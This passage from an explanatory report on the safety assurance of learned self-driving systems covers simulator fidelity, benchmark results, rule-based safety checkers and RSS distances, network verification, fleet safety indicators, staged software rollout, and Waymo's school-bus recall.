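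False failures also matter because engineers may spend weeks correcting a fault that exists only in the simulator, and may make the car worse on real streets. The University of York therefore advises developers to establish trust in both positive and negative results, and in the simulation software and its sensor data.

Some disagreement between simulator and track results is due to chance. If the car stops in only half of its attempts at a particular tram stop, two track runs will disagree half the time. The developer needs to repeat track tests to find out how much they vary before attributing a mismatch to the simulator.

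### The right output for the wrong reason

A simulated test can also give the right result for the wrong reason. On the test track, a model might stop because of the passenger, while in the simulator it stops because of the tram's open doors. The simulated test then doesn't show whether the model would stop for a passenger who steps down after the doors have started to close.

*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) distinguishes four ways in which a synthetic image can match reality: in its appearance, in the model's internal processing, in the model's output, and in the consequences for safety. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025), by WMG researchers, adds a comparison of the image areas on which the output depends. The method maps these areas in a real image and its synthetic counterpart by searching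 each for the smallest change that would alter the output. If the two maps differ too much, the synthetic image fails, even if it looks right and produces the right output. A developer can set the limit by measuring how much the maps differ between matched real images.

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues tested this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), using 96 image pairs, ten image generators and three models, which estimated the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In 426 of the resulting 2,880 comparisons (15 per cent), the synthetic image ranked well on appearance and output, but the maps ranked among the poorer matches.

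These rankings are relative, so the 15 per cent figure does not imply that the other simulations were good. Outputs for the real and synthetic images often agreed poorly. With the basic generator, the marked drivable areas overlapped by only 38 per cent on average. The generator with the largest pixel error had the highest overlap, at 58 per cent. The generator with the best-looking images would therefore have been a poor choice for testing the drivable-area model.

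The maps also need checking, because different methods of making them ranked the generators inconsistently for two of the three models. Using the maps to adjust an image generator improved the match in the 2025 study, but retraining the generators with them brought no significant improvement in the 2026 study. None of the three models drives a car, and Safaei and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate.

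It is also harder to apply to what-if tests, which have no real-world counterpart to compare with. Safaei and colleagues suggest checking instead that the model keeps relying on the same evidence when the tester makes small, controlled changes. For example, if the tester moves the sun and the model starts relying on the passenger's shadow instead of the passenger, that case is worth testing on the track.

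### UN guidance and DriveSafeSim

New UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The guidance on these rules is not yet final. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) pairs the text of the rules with explanations and examples, and covers frameworks for judging simulations. The UN's main forum for vehicle regulation will consider a revised version in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027 (UNECE, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

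Similar criteria already exist in Europe. The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems includes criteria for judging results from virtual tools. It considers five properties:

- capability, or what the simulator can do and the risks of using it
- accuracy, or how well it reproduces real data
- correctness, or how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, which includes the training its users need
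- fitness for purpose, or how well it suits this system and its ODD

Fitness for purpose matters most for the move to the tram city. A simulator that reproduces London bus stops well may still reproduce snow or people getting off trams poorly, so the developer would need new paired tests for those conditions. The regulators who wrote the draft UN rules explained in March 2026 that the draft relied more on safety cases and audits than on fixed pass marks. A manufacturer will therefore probably have to argue for its own limit on false passes, and an assessor will have to decide whether to accept it.

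DriveSafeSim, the follow-on to DriveSafeAI by Wayve and WMG, is meant to provide a method for this. According to Zenzic's *DriveSafeSim*, the government-funded project aims to show that simulation is a credible source for training and testing AI-driven vehicles at scale. The project plans a *Fidelity Assurance Framework* to evaluate a simulator both across the ODD and by the car's behaviour. The framework might show that a simulator is good enough for following traffic in rain but not for pulling out around a tram at night.

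The project does not appear to have published any results. The two papers by Safaei and colleagues deal with the same problem, but a British research council and Siemens funded the later one. The University of Warwick's *Test Environment* also describes a broader question for WMG, which is how to consolidate safety evidence across environments. The developer can't simply add simulated miles to road miles in a 3/n calculation, because a simulator that misses a danger once will probably miss it every time.

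### What happened when researchers added 100 scenarios

Tests in a good simulator can still overstate a learned driver's safety if they leave out common hazards. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) adds 100 scenarios to Bench2Drive, a standard closed-loop test in CARLA. The new scenarios include work zones, people crossing where drivers do not expect them, and road users hidden from view, such as a child behind a stopped bus.

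The researchers tested two public research models without retraining them. LEAD uses cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. SimLingo, the subject of the partial safety case by Yu and colleagues, uses only cameras. The *driving score*, out of 100, is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each collision, red-light violation or other infraction. LEAD's score fell from 94.70 on Bench2Drive to 39.95 on the new scenarios, and SimLingo's fell from 85.07 to 41.00.

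| Scenarios | Number | LEAD: driving score | LEAD: routes with a collision | SimLingo: driving score | SimLingo: routes with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work zones | 75 | 39.11 | 27 | 33.29 | 34 |
| Jaywalking | 10 | 40.64 | 7 | 55.76 | 5 |
| Hidden road users | 15 | 43.66 | 9 | 69.71 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 39.95 | 43 | 41.00 | 45 |

Unfamiliar graphics probably do not explain the failures, since the models had trained in CARLA, including in the towns used for the tests. Bad weather does not explain all of them either, because all three of LEAD's red-light violations and four of SimLingo's six happened on clear days. The models seem to have learned the situations in their training data without learning what a row of barrels means for their lane.

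Sahu and colleagues also introduce a *SafeDriving Score*, which gives LEAD 11.85 and SimLingo 15.27. These low scores mostly reflect comfort. The extra safety penalties, such as those for hitting traffic cones or failing to brake before a crash, lower LEAD's score only from 39.95 to 36.88. The researchers then multiply that by 0.321, the average share of short stretches in which the car's movements stayed smooth. A car could lose points for braking hard to avoid a child, so the collision counts are a better guide to safety.

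Some of the collisions may also have been hard to avoid. In one stormy night scenario, a running child became visible to SimLingo's camera 0.65 seconds before the car hit her at 35.9 km/h. At a steady 36 km/h, the car would have been 6.5 metres away when she appeared. Even if the brakes had taken hold after 0.3 seconds and slowed the car at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 26 km/h. A careful driver might have approached more slowly, but the study gives no results for human drivers, so we cannot tell how many of the 100 scenarios a careful human would pass.

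The collision counts do not predict how a commercial system would perform. Wayve, for example, trains its model on real driving, with far more data and computing power than most university groups have. An outsider could not find out how Wayve's model drives on real roads by running it in CARLA, because the artificial-looking images might make it fail. But the study does show that a model can score highly on a standard test and still collide often in ordinary hazards that the test does not emphasise. A commercial developer that reports a high score from its own simulator should therefore also report results on scenarios that someone else chose.

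### When the simulator shares the driver's blind spots

Testing a learned driver in a learned simulator can be circular. If the same company trains both on the same recordings, and those recordings contain few people getting off trams, the driver may be bad at predicting how these people move and the simulator bad at reproducing it. The simulated passengers might all wait by the doors, in which case the driver would pass every test without the developer learning anything about real passengers.

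A simulator misses more of a learned driver's faults when the situations it cannot reproduce are also the ones the driver handles badly. A simulator that cannot reproduce one situation in ten would miss about a tenth of the faults if its gaps were unrelated to the driver's, but it could miss most of them if both sets of gaps came from the same missing recordings.

*GAIA-2* describes a simulator that can build scenes from the internal representations of a proprietary driving model. If a tester used representations from the driver being tested, any details the driver missed could also be missing from the test. The tester can avoid this by giving GAIA-2 structured descriptions of the scene instead.

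One good reply to the worry is that the driver and the simulator learn different tasks, so they need not make the same mistakes. A driver can do well in training while ignoring much of the picture, but a video model has to reproduce all of it. The video model may therefore have learned how people step off a tram from recordings that barely affected the driver. Another good reply is that people can choose which events to simulate. If a tram driver explains that passengers often run across the lane to catch a connecting bus, an engineer can specify that scene even if the simulator would rarely have produced it unprompted.

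A developer can also run the same scenario in a simulator with hand-written physics, such as CARLA. Its streets look less realistic, but its errors have different causes, so when the two simulators give different results, the developer knows which tests to repeat on a track. Even when the results match, both simulators could misrepresent how passengers behave, because the programmers who wrote the pedestrians' movements may never have observed people at a tram stop.

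The best way to check the simulator is to compare it with recordings that neither it nor the driving model has trained on. The developer could film a few thousand people leaving trams, with no automated car nearby, and compare them with the simulated passengers. If 20 per cent of the real passengers step into the lane without looking and only 2 per cent of the simulated ones do, the developer should correct the simulator before using it to estimate how often the car would hit someone. The developer could still use the uncorrected simulator to look for faults, since a failure with overly careful passengers is a good reason to repeat the test on the track.

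## Can the design of the car limit the harm of a wrong decision?

Some of the learned driver's faults will reach the road, however thoroughly the developer tests it. The developer can still design the car so that a wrong decision does not always become a wrong movement. Usually, the learned driver proposes a path or command, and a simpler component checks it before the car carries it out.

### A learned driver with a checker

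*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes a common form of this design, the *simplex architecture*. An *advanced controller*, here the learned driver, is designed to make the trip quick and comfortable as well as safe. A *baseline controller* does little except keep the car safe, usually by braking. A *decision module* checks a fixed safety condition and gives control to the baseline controller when the condition is about to fail. The learned driver gets control back if the situation becomes safe again. Other checkers correct a command instead of replacing it. If the learned driver's command would take the car past open tram doors at 40 km/h, such a checker might lower the speed to 15 km/h.

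The car's safety then depends on the decision module and the baseline controller in the situations the rules cover. Engineers can write down what these parts must do, trace each requirement to code and sometimes prove that the rules work. ISO 26262 lets a developer divide a strict requirement between sufficiently independent parts, and one part may carry all of it. The checker can therefore take integrity level D for a hazard while the network, which could not meet it, stays at ordinary quality management. But if the checker gets its list of pedestrians from the network, the network must also meet the strict requirement.

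### What a fallback stop requires

When the checker rejects a plan, the car needs a safer alternative. Waabi, a company that develops self-driving lorries, says its vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition after any single independent fault or any single set of dependent faults. A dependent set might be a failed power supply that shuts down the main computer and half the cameras. To stop safely after that, the vehicle needs backup power, steering and brakes, and enough sensing to follow a path.

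A wrong decision can also leave the car with no safe way to stop. The developer can prevent some of these cases by having the checker approve a plan only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. The car stores the stopping manoeuvre from the last approved plan and follows it if the next plan fails the check. At 50 km/h, with ten plans a second, the car travels 1.4 metres between checks, so the stored manoeuvre is nearly up to date.

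The car must also stop somewhere safe. A tram travelling at 50 km/h and slowing at 1.2 metres per second squared, a plausible rate for ordinary braking, needs about 80 metres to stop. If a car avoids a collision by halting on the rails 60 metres ahead of the tram, the tram may hit it. The tram city's developer therefore has to mark the places where the car must not stop, and make the checker keep the car out of them until there is room to leave.

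### The following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for such a checker is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), developed by researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology. RSS puts the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical form. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which sets out RSS, starts from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

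The first rule becomes a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B))

- d is the smallest safe distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car.
- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
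- B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. In the worst case, the rear car covers 4.3 metres during its response time and reaches 14.5 metres per second, then takes another 26.2 metres to stop. The front car stops in 12.1 metres. The safe gap is therefore 4.3 + 26.2 − 12.1, or about 18.4 metres.

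If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake at b or harder after the response time. Under this rule, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so it is enough to check those two moments. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and a similar one for cars approaching each other. In heavy traffic, the checker can calculate a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle and apply the strictest.

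The proof holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than B, the rear car brakes at least as hard as assumed, and the rear car's sensors measure distances and speeds correctly. If the front car hits a tram and stops instantly, the 18.4-metre gap is too short. The rear car would hit the front car at about 35 km/h if it braked at 4 metres per second squared, or at about 12 km/h if it braked at 7.

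The values also depend on the driving domain. On packed snow, the safe gap would rise to about 25 metres if our car could brake at only 2 metres per second squared and the car in front, on winter tyres, could brake at 3. A checker with London's values would accept a gap of 18.4 metres. Moving the rule to the tram city is therefore easy only if the developer also changes the values and the car can identify the road surface.

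More cautious values have drawbacks. As B grows without limit, the gap in the example rises to 30.5 metres, as if the car in front were standing still. A lane of cars 4.5 metres long could carry about 2,200 an hour at the shorter gap and 1,400 at the longer one. Other drivers would also pull into the longer gaps, making the car brake again. RSS deals with what the car might hit, so it offers little protection when sudden braking surprises the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values, because these values determine what each driver may assume about the others.

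### When the checker misses the same pedestrian

The main objection to checkers is that a distance rule cannot protect someone the car has not detected. If low sun keeps the network from detecting a tram passenger in the lane, a checker that uses the network's list of objects will treat the lane as empty and approve the plan. The car will then hit her even if the checker's code has no errors and its rule has been proven.

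One reply is to give the checker its own sensors, such as radar and lidar, which do not depend on sunlight. But a person reflects much less radar than a tram does, so the tram's echo may hide a passenger beside its doors, and falling snow can interfere with lidar and cameras at the same time. Merely feeding radar into the same network gives that network more information but does not give the car an independent check.

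The checker can also use a different method. It could use a simple program that checks for any solid object in the car's path, instead of a trained network that recognises people. Such a program doesn't need to identify a person carrying a mattress as a person.

A third approach is for the car to assume that space is occupied unless its sensors show that it is free. This protects people who are still hidden from view. If someone might step out from behind a tram door 10 metres ahead, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time from up to about 36 km/h. If the door is only 1 metre ahead, the limit falls to about 8 km/h. That speed may be reasonable beside an open tram door, but a car that slowed this much for every parked van would make very little progress through a city.

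These replies work to the extent that the checker's failures are independent of the learned driver's. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatal accident in a billion hours and argue that on the order of 100,000 hours of data can validate the sensing, because at least two independent subsystems detect each object. The arithmetic is roughly right if the subsystems fail independently. Two subsystems that each failed once in 32,000 hours would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours, and 95,000 hours without a failure would support each rate under the 3/n rule.

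But if the second subsystem also failed in 1 per cent of the hours in which the first did, they would fail together once in 3.2 million hours, about 300 times too often. The 95,000 hours of data would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including even one joint failure.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all the programmers to handle correctly. Different sensors should fail together less often than these programs did, but it isn't safe to assume that their failures are unrelated.

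The developer could measure the overlap directly by collecting cases in which the learned driver missed a person and running the checker on them. If the checker detected the person in all 300 cases, the developer could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the checker misses no more than 1 per cent of the people the learned driver misses. This would be good evidence that the checker is useful, but far short of what a target of one in a billion hours requires.

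### Five rules around an end-to-end driver

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker on TransFuser v6, an end-to-end model from the same LEAD research as the one that collided so often in Safe2Drive. The checker leaves the model unchanged and applies five rules to its commands, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the checker replaces it with the nearest command that obeys all five.

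The obstacle rule combines some of the replies above. It checks only along the model's planned path, so it does not brake for every car parked at the kerb. One channel uses the objects the network has recognised, and another uses radar to find anything solid. The rule then calculates an RSS-style stopping distance and uses whichever channel gives the stricter limit.

The test, Fail2Drive, has 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, but one uses familiar objects and the other uses unfamiliar ones. The researchers ran each route three times with the guard.

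| Measure | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes: routes completed cleanly | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Familiar scenes: driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Unfamiliar scenes: routes completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Unfamiliar scenes: driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with scenery | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
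| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard seems to prevent about half the collisions with pedestrians and scenery. If the collision figures cover the 300 runs on unfamiliar scenes, pedestrian collisions fell from 19 runs to 9 and vehicle collisions from 14 to 10, and chance could easily explain the drop in vehicle collisions. The researchers took the overall results without the guard from a public leaderboard instead of rerunning the test themselves, so small differences in set-up may have contributed to the overall difference.

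The drawback was delay, which raised the share of routes that ran out of time by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, where the model already did well, the share completed cleanly fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that a benchmark should not treat a cautious stop like a crash. That is fair, but in real traffic a stop would add a risk that the score leaves out, because human drivers behind may not expect it.

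The guard worked best when the model had failed to recognise something solid. In one test, the model accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the radar channel stopped the car. In another, the model drove into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only brake because it can't plan a better path. The researchers count this as a timeout instead of a collision, but a car stopped in the oncoming lane of a real street is not in a safe place. The guard also acts only on what the perception system detects.

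### A mathematical limit on steering errors

A checker limits a wrong command during the drive. Engineers can also try to limit it beforehand through *formal verification* of the network, which calculates how far the output could move for every input in a defined set. One method, *bound propagation*, takes a range of possible inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every possible output. This range may be wider than the true one.

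Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried this on four small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images at a constant 20 mph. They used two roads in the CARLA simulator, a highway and an urban arterial. For each road, they trained one network on clear conditions and another on clear conditions plus fog, night and low sun.

At many points along each road, they took one image in clear conditions and another from exactly the same position in, say, fog. They blended the two as

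x(s) = x_clear + s (x_fog − x_clear),

where s runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). The calculation then covered every value of s. The car had 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. Ghalan and colleagues calculated that a steady steering error of 1.2 per cent of the maximum steering angle, or about 0.84 degrees, would use this up in 1.85 seconds. They certified a network if its average error along the road stayed below that limit for every combination of fog strengths.

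| Road and condition | Trained on clear only: drove / certified | Trained on all four: drove / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, fog | Pass / yes | Pass / yes |
| Highway, night | Fail / no | Pass / yes |
| Highway, low sun | Fail / no | Pass / yes |
| Arterial, fog | Fail / no | Pass / no |
| Arterial, night | Fail / no | Pass / no |
| Arterial, low sun | Fail / no | Pass / yes |

No certified network left its lane. The highway results are weaker evidence than the arterial results, because the researchers chose the 1.85 seconds using highway laps and then kept that value for the arterial. On the arterial, two cases passed that the calculation had not certified. The calculation was not necessarily wrong about them, because it allows for fog whose strength varies from point to point, while each drive used one strength throughout.

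Ghalan and colleagues' most interesting claim is that their method found failures between the test cases. For the network trained in clear conditions, the largest calculated error in fog on the arterial was 1.01 times the limit, at strength s = 0.41. In full fog, the calculated error was 0.69 times the limit, yet the car left its lane. The failure calculated at s = 0.41 therefore does not explain the lane departure. The researchers have not yet run driving tests at intermediate fog strengths and call this evidence preliminary.

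The certificate also has a safety weakness because it averages the error over the whole route (133 points on the arterial), so a drift to the left on one street can cancel a drift to the right on another. An error ten times the limit at a single point would add less than 0.08 of the limit to the average, but it might take the car out of its lane. The researchers tried using the worst point instead, but that rejected networks that drove well.

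This is a promising way to test small networks, and an assessor with access to the weights could repeat it in minutes. But it is still far from covering a case like the tram city. The largest of the four networks has about 102,000 simple units, far fewer than networks in production cars, and controls only the steering. The method could not handle CARLA's randomly changing rain, and the set of images contains nothing like a passenger stepping down in front of the car. For now, a proof about a few lines of checking code covers more of the ways the car could kill someone than a proof about the driving network does.

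### Can the car tell when it is out of its depth?

A checker would be more useful if it received an *uncertainty estimate*, a number that should rise when the network's output is less reliable. One method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network several times on the same image, randomly switching off different parts each time. If a pedestrian appears in some runs and not in others, that disagreement is a reason for the car to slow down. But if the network has never learned to recognise a particular kind of pedestrian, it may miss her in every run, and the uncertainty estimate will be low even though the output is wrong.

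*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) presents a design for self-parking cars that combines this kind of estimate with the current weather, light and speed. The car's confidence can then fall in heavy rain even if the network's outputs agree. The work is a proof of concept, and experts supply many of the starting probabilities, so it does not establish how often the car would get a warning before it missed a pedestrian.

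The paper also shows why engineers should review limits that a computer has learned from simulated drives. One of its example rules excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h in the same light and fog if the rain is not too heavy. Together, the rules would make 50 km/h unacceptable but 60 km/h acceptable in those conditions.

*Out-of-domain detection* checks whether the input resembles the training data at all. It can miss many unfamiliar inputs. In 2021, Yiyou Sun, Chuan Guo and Yixuan Li tested several methods on everyday photographs, with each detector set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. The simplest method missed about two thirds of the unfamiliar images, and their own missed about a third. Newer methods do better on such tests, but they may still miss an unfamiliar tram stop that differs from a familiar one in only a small part of the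 picture.

Accepting 95 per cent of familiar images means rejecting the other 5 per cent, which at ten images a second would be a false alarm every two seconds. The car can wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but at 50 km/h it travels almost 14 metres for each second it waits. The warning is therefore better suited to slow changes, such as thickening fog, than to a passenger who appears suddenly. In thickening fog, the car has time to slow down and widen its following distance. Disagreement between sensors is another useful warning, because it does not depend on the network checking itself.

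### What Waymo and Wayve have disclosed

Waymo's current design has a learned driver and a checker. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a Waymo blog post from December 2025, describes a large model trained end to end. One part of the model combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, this second part can prompt the car to take another route.

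The parts of the model exchange information mainly as long lists of numbers that people cannot read. But the model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and a map of the road, which allow the car to check in real time whether its driving is correct and safe. A separate validation layer on board verifies the paths that the learned model generates. This layer could use the list of objects to check whether a path would hit one of them, which it could not do if the model produced only the path.

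The post does not answer the most important question, which is whether the validation layer perceives the road independently of the main model. Waymo does say that the main model produces signals for validating paths, so the layer gets some of its information from the model it is checking. Waymo's low crash rate shows that the whole system works well in its cities, but without figures on how often the layer rejects a path, outsiders cannot tell how much the layer contributes to that safety.

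Wayve has disclosed less. Kendall uses "safe by design" to describe an architecture that learns end to end but is also functionally safe and can support a safety case for its behaviour. He told Sequoia Capital that cameras alone can reach human level, and that cars meant to drive without supervision should add radar and a front lidar for redundancy. He put the cost of the whole sensor set at under $2,000. These sensors would make an independent checker possible, but Kendall describes training the driving model on their data.

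Other details come from less direct sources. Wayve has advertised for a safety engineer to analyse hazards and help decide on "decompositions", the usual term for dividing a safety requirement between parts. According to *Head of Operational Safety*, a job listing on Simplify that includes company news, the Nissan robotaxi that will use Wayve's driver has two NVIDIA computers, and Nissan is developing it with "fully redundant systems". But if both computers run the same network on the same images, they will miss the same pedestrians.

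Wayve does not appear to have published a description of a separate checker, though it may well have one. An assessor should therefore ask what can overrule the learned driving model, which sensors that component uses, and what happened the last hundred times it intervened.

### Should engineers put hand-written rules around a learned driver?

Kendall, who distrusts hybrids of rules and learning, says they can add cost and complexity. He also thinks it naive to expect that someone could trace an intelligent machine's behaviour to the one line of code that caused an outcome. Large sets of rules do have practical problems. Each rule covers a particular kind of situation, and city streets have a huge number of them. Rules can also block good driving. A checker that can only brake may stop the learned driver from steering around a child when braking alone would be too late. Patiño Idarraga and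 colleagues had to relax their obstacle rule whenever the model was clearly planning to go round something.

Their benchmark also offers some evidence for hand-written rules. A rule-based driver with perfect information about the simulated world completed 95.3 per cent of the unfamiliar routes cleanly, while a learned planner that also had privileged information managed 58.0 per cent. The same researchers supplied that version of the rule-based driver, so it may suit the test unusually well, and no real car has perfect information. The result suggests that rules can work well once the car knows what is around it, but engineers have had to use machine learning for that perception.

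An incomplete set of rules can still help. Hasuo points out that a checker can enforce the rules it has and leave the learned driver in control everywhere else. He also argues that a proven rule stays proven, so engineers can add to the set over decades. The developer of a car for the tram city could start with rules for situations where the physics is simple and a mistake could kill someone, such as following distance, speed past open tram doors and stopping on rails.

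Kendall's point about interpretability is a reason to accept that nobody will fully explain the learned driver, but it doesn't rule out a small checker whose decisions people can explain. The strongest objection to such a checker is that it would brake needlessly. The developer can measure this before release by running the checker in supervised cars and recording when it would have braked, without letting it act. If it would have braked 50 times in a week, and the safety drivers agree with only two of those decisions, its rules need more work before it controls the brakes.

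## How is safety kept up after release, when the model and the roads change?

The tram city's safety case describes one version of the software, on the streets as they were during testing. Within a year, the developer may have retrained the model several times, and the city may have moved tram stops or bought trams with different doors. The developer has to notice when a claim in the safety case stops being true, and change the model without making other claims false.

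### Indicators tied to claims

A *safety performance indicator* (SPI) is a measurement that the developer ties to a particular claim in the safety case, with a threshold beyond which the claim is in doubt. UL 4600 requires developers to use SPIs. However, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that published examples often leave unclear how an indicator contributes to safety. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) supports attaching each SPI to a claim to check whether the claim's assumptions still hold. A fleet's total crash rate is of little use for this, because almost any claim failing could cause a rise.

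With 50 cars driving two million miles a year, the tram city's developer might use these two:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows down for passengers leaving trams | Share of passes beside open tram doors at more than 15 km/h | 1 in 10,000 |
| Staff withdraw the fleet before snow settles | Share of each month's miles on settled snow | 0.1 per cent, or about 167 miles |

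If each car passes 40 trams with open doors a day, the fleet has about 60,000 such encounters a month, and six fast passes would put it exactly at the tram-door threshold. A fleet whose underlying rate is at the threshold could easily have seven or eight in a month by chance, so the developer might wait for 11 before declaring a breach. That fleet would reach 11 in about 4 per cent of months, while a fleet with three times the permitted rate would do so in about 97 per cent. A single fast pass with somebody in the lane should still lead to an investigation the same day.

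The fleet could breach the snow threshold in one evening if all 50 cars drove four miles each on fresh snow. The developer would then know that the withdrawal procedure had failed, even if no car had skidded.

Indicators can fail too. If the developer uses the cars' own cameras to detect whether a tram's doors were open, a car that fails to detect open doors will also leave the encounter out of its log. Ratiu and colleagues propose *meta-SPIs*, which monitor how well the indicators themselves perform. The developer could compare the cars' logs with video from the trams. If the trams recorded 20 fast passes and the cars logged only 12 of them, the indicator would be missing 40 per cent.

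### Why retraining needs more than a patch test

Programmers who patch conventional software can list the changed lines and look for the functions that depend on them. Retraining a model can change any of its weights, so engineers must instead compare how the old and new versions behave.

An overall score is a poor way to compare two versions of a driving model. Suppose version 1 passes 19,800 of 20,000 tests and version 2 passes 19,860. Version 2 may have passed 120 tests that version 1 failed, but failed 60 that version 1 passed. Some of those 60 may involve buses or cyclists, even if the retraining was meant to help with trams. The developer needs to look at each of these failures before release.

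A careful release could go through five stages:

1. In the *regression suite*, the team reruns its earlier tests, including one for every fault it has ever fixed. A new failure that could injure someone stops the release.
2. In simulation, version 2 drives thousands of variations of the tram scenes and of similar scenes that the retraining was not meant to affect. The team repeats a sample on a track to check the simulator.
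3. Supervisors drive with version 2 in every city that will receive it, which should expose common local problems.
4. In a *staged rollout*, the developer installs version 2 in a few driverless cars and adds more only while the SPIs stay within their thresholds.
5. If an SPI breaches its threshold, the developer performs a *rollback*, which means reinstalling version 1.

The value of a staged rollout depends on how long the developer's staff take to respond to a fault. Suppose version 2 has a fault that appears in one of every 1,000 tram-door encounters. The developer needs about 3,000 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, which takes 15 days with five cars and a day and a half with 50. Either way, the fleet will make about three mistakes by then. But if the staff then need two weeks to diagnose the fault and act, 50 cars will make about 28 more mistakes, while five cars will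 make about three more.

Rollback also needs preparation. Version 1 may not have the new location of a tram stop that the city has moved, and it will still have the fault that version 2 was meant to fix. The developer should keep version 1 up to date and tested until version 2 has proved safe.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how these methods can work and fail. All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a stop sign that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped near such a bus, then drove around it while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped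 school bus*, NHTSA, 2025). Waymo replied that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible (*Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, NewsNation).

Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. As an unintended result, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The tram city's developer could make the same mistake, because its car must both keep clear of the rails and wait beside open doors.

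Waymo's monitoring found the fault. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed buses with extended stop arms. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed in December.

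At its usual rate, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, from the first known event to the last installation. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault but no collisions, so the fault would not have shown up in a crash rate, though it showed up within weeks in a measure of behaviour at bus stops. The release had taken almost a month to reach most of the fleet, and Waymo reports no earlier event from that rollout. A rollout lasting only days can easily include too few encounters with school buses to expose such a fault. Waymo also gives no reason for choosing a new fix over a rollback, although it says the previous release did not have the problem.

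The violations continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports 20 in Austin as of 1 December, and six in Atlanta. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports at least 22 in Austin by 19 December, with children visible in seven of the videos. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta by late January.

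Waymo's explanation probably covers only some of these cases. Atlanta's count began in May 2025, before the August release. The filing also describes cars that drove on after stopping or beginning to stop, but Koopman says in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many videos show cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. An SPI can show that the claim about school buses has failed, but engineers still have to find every cause.

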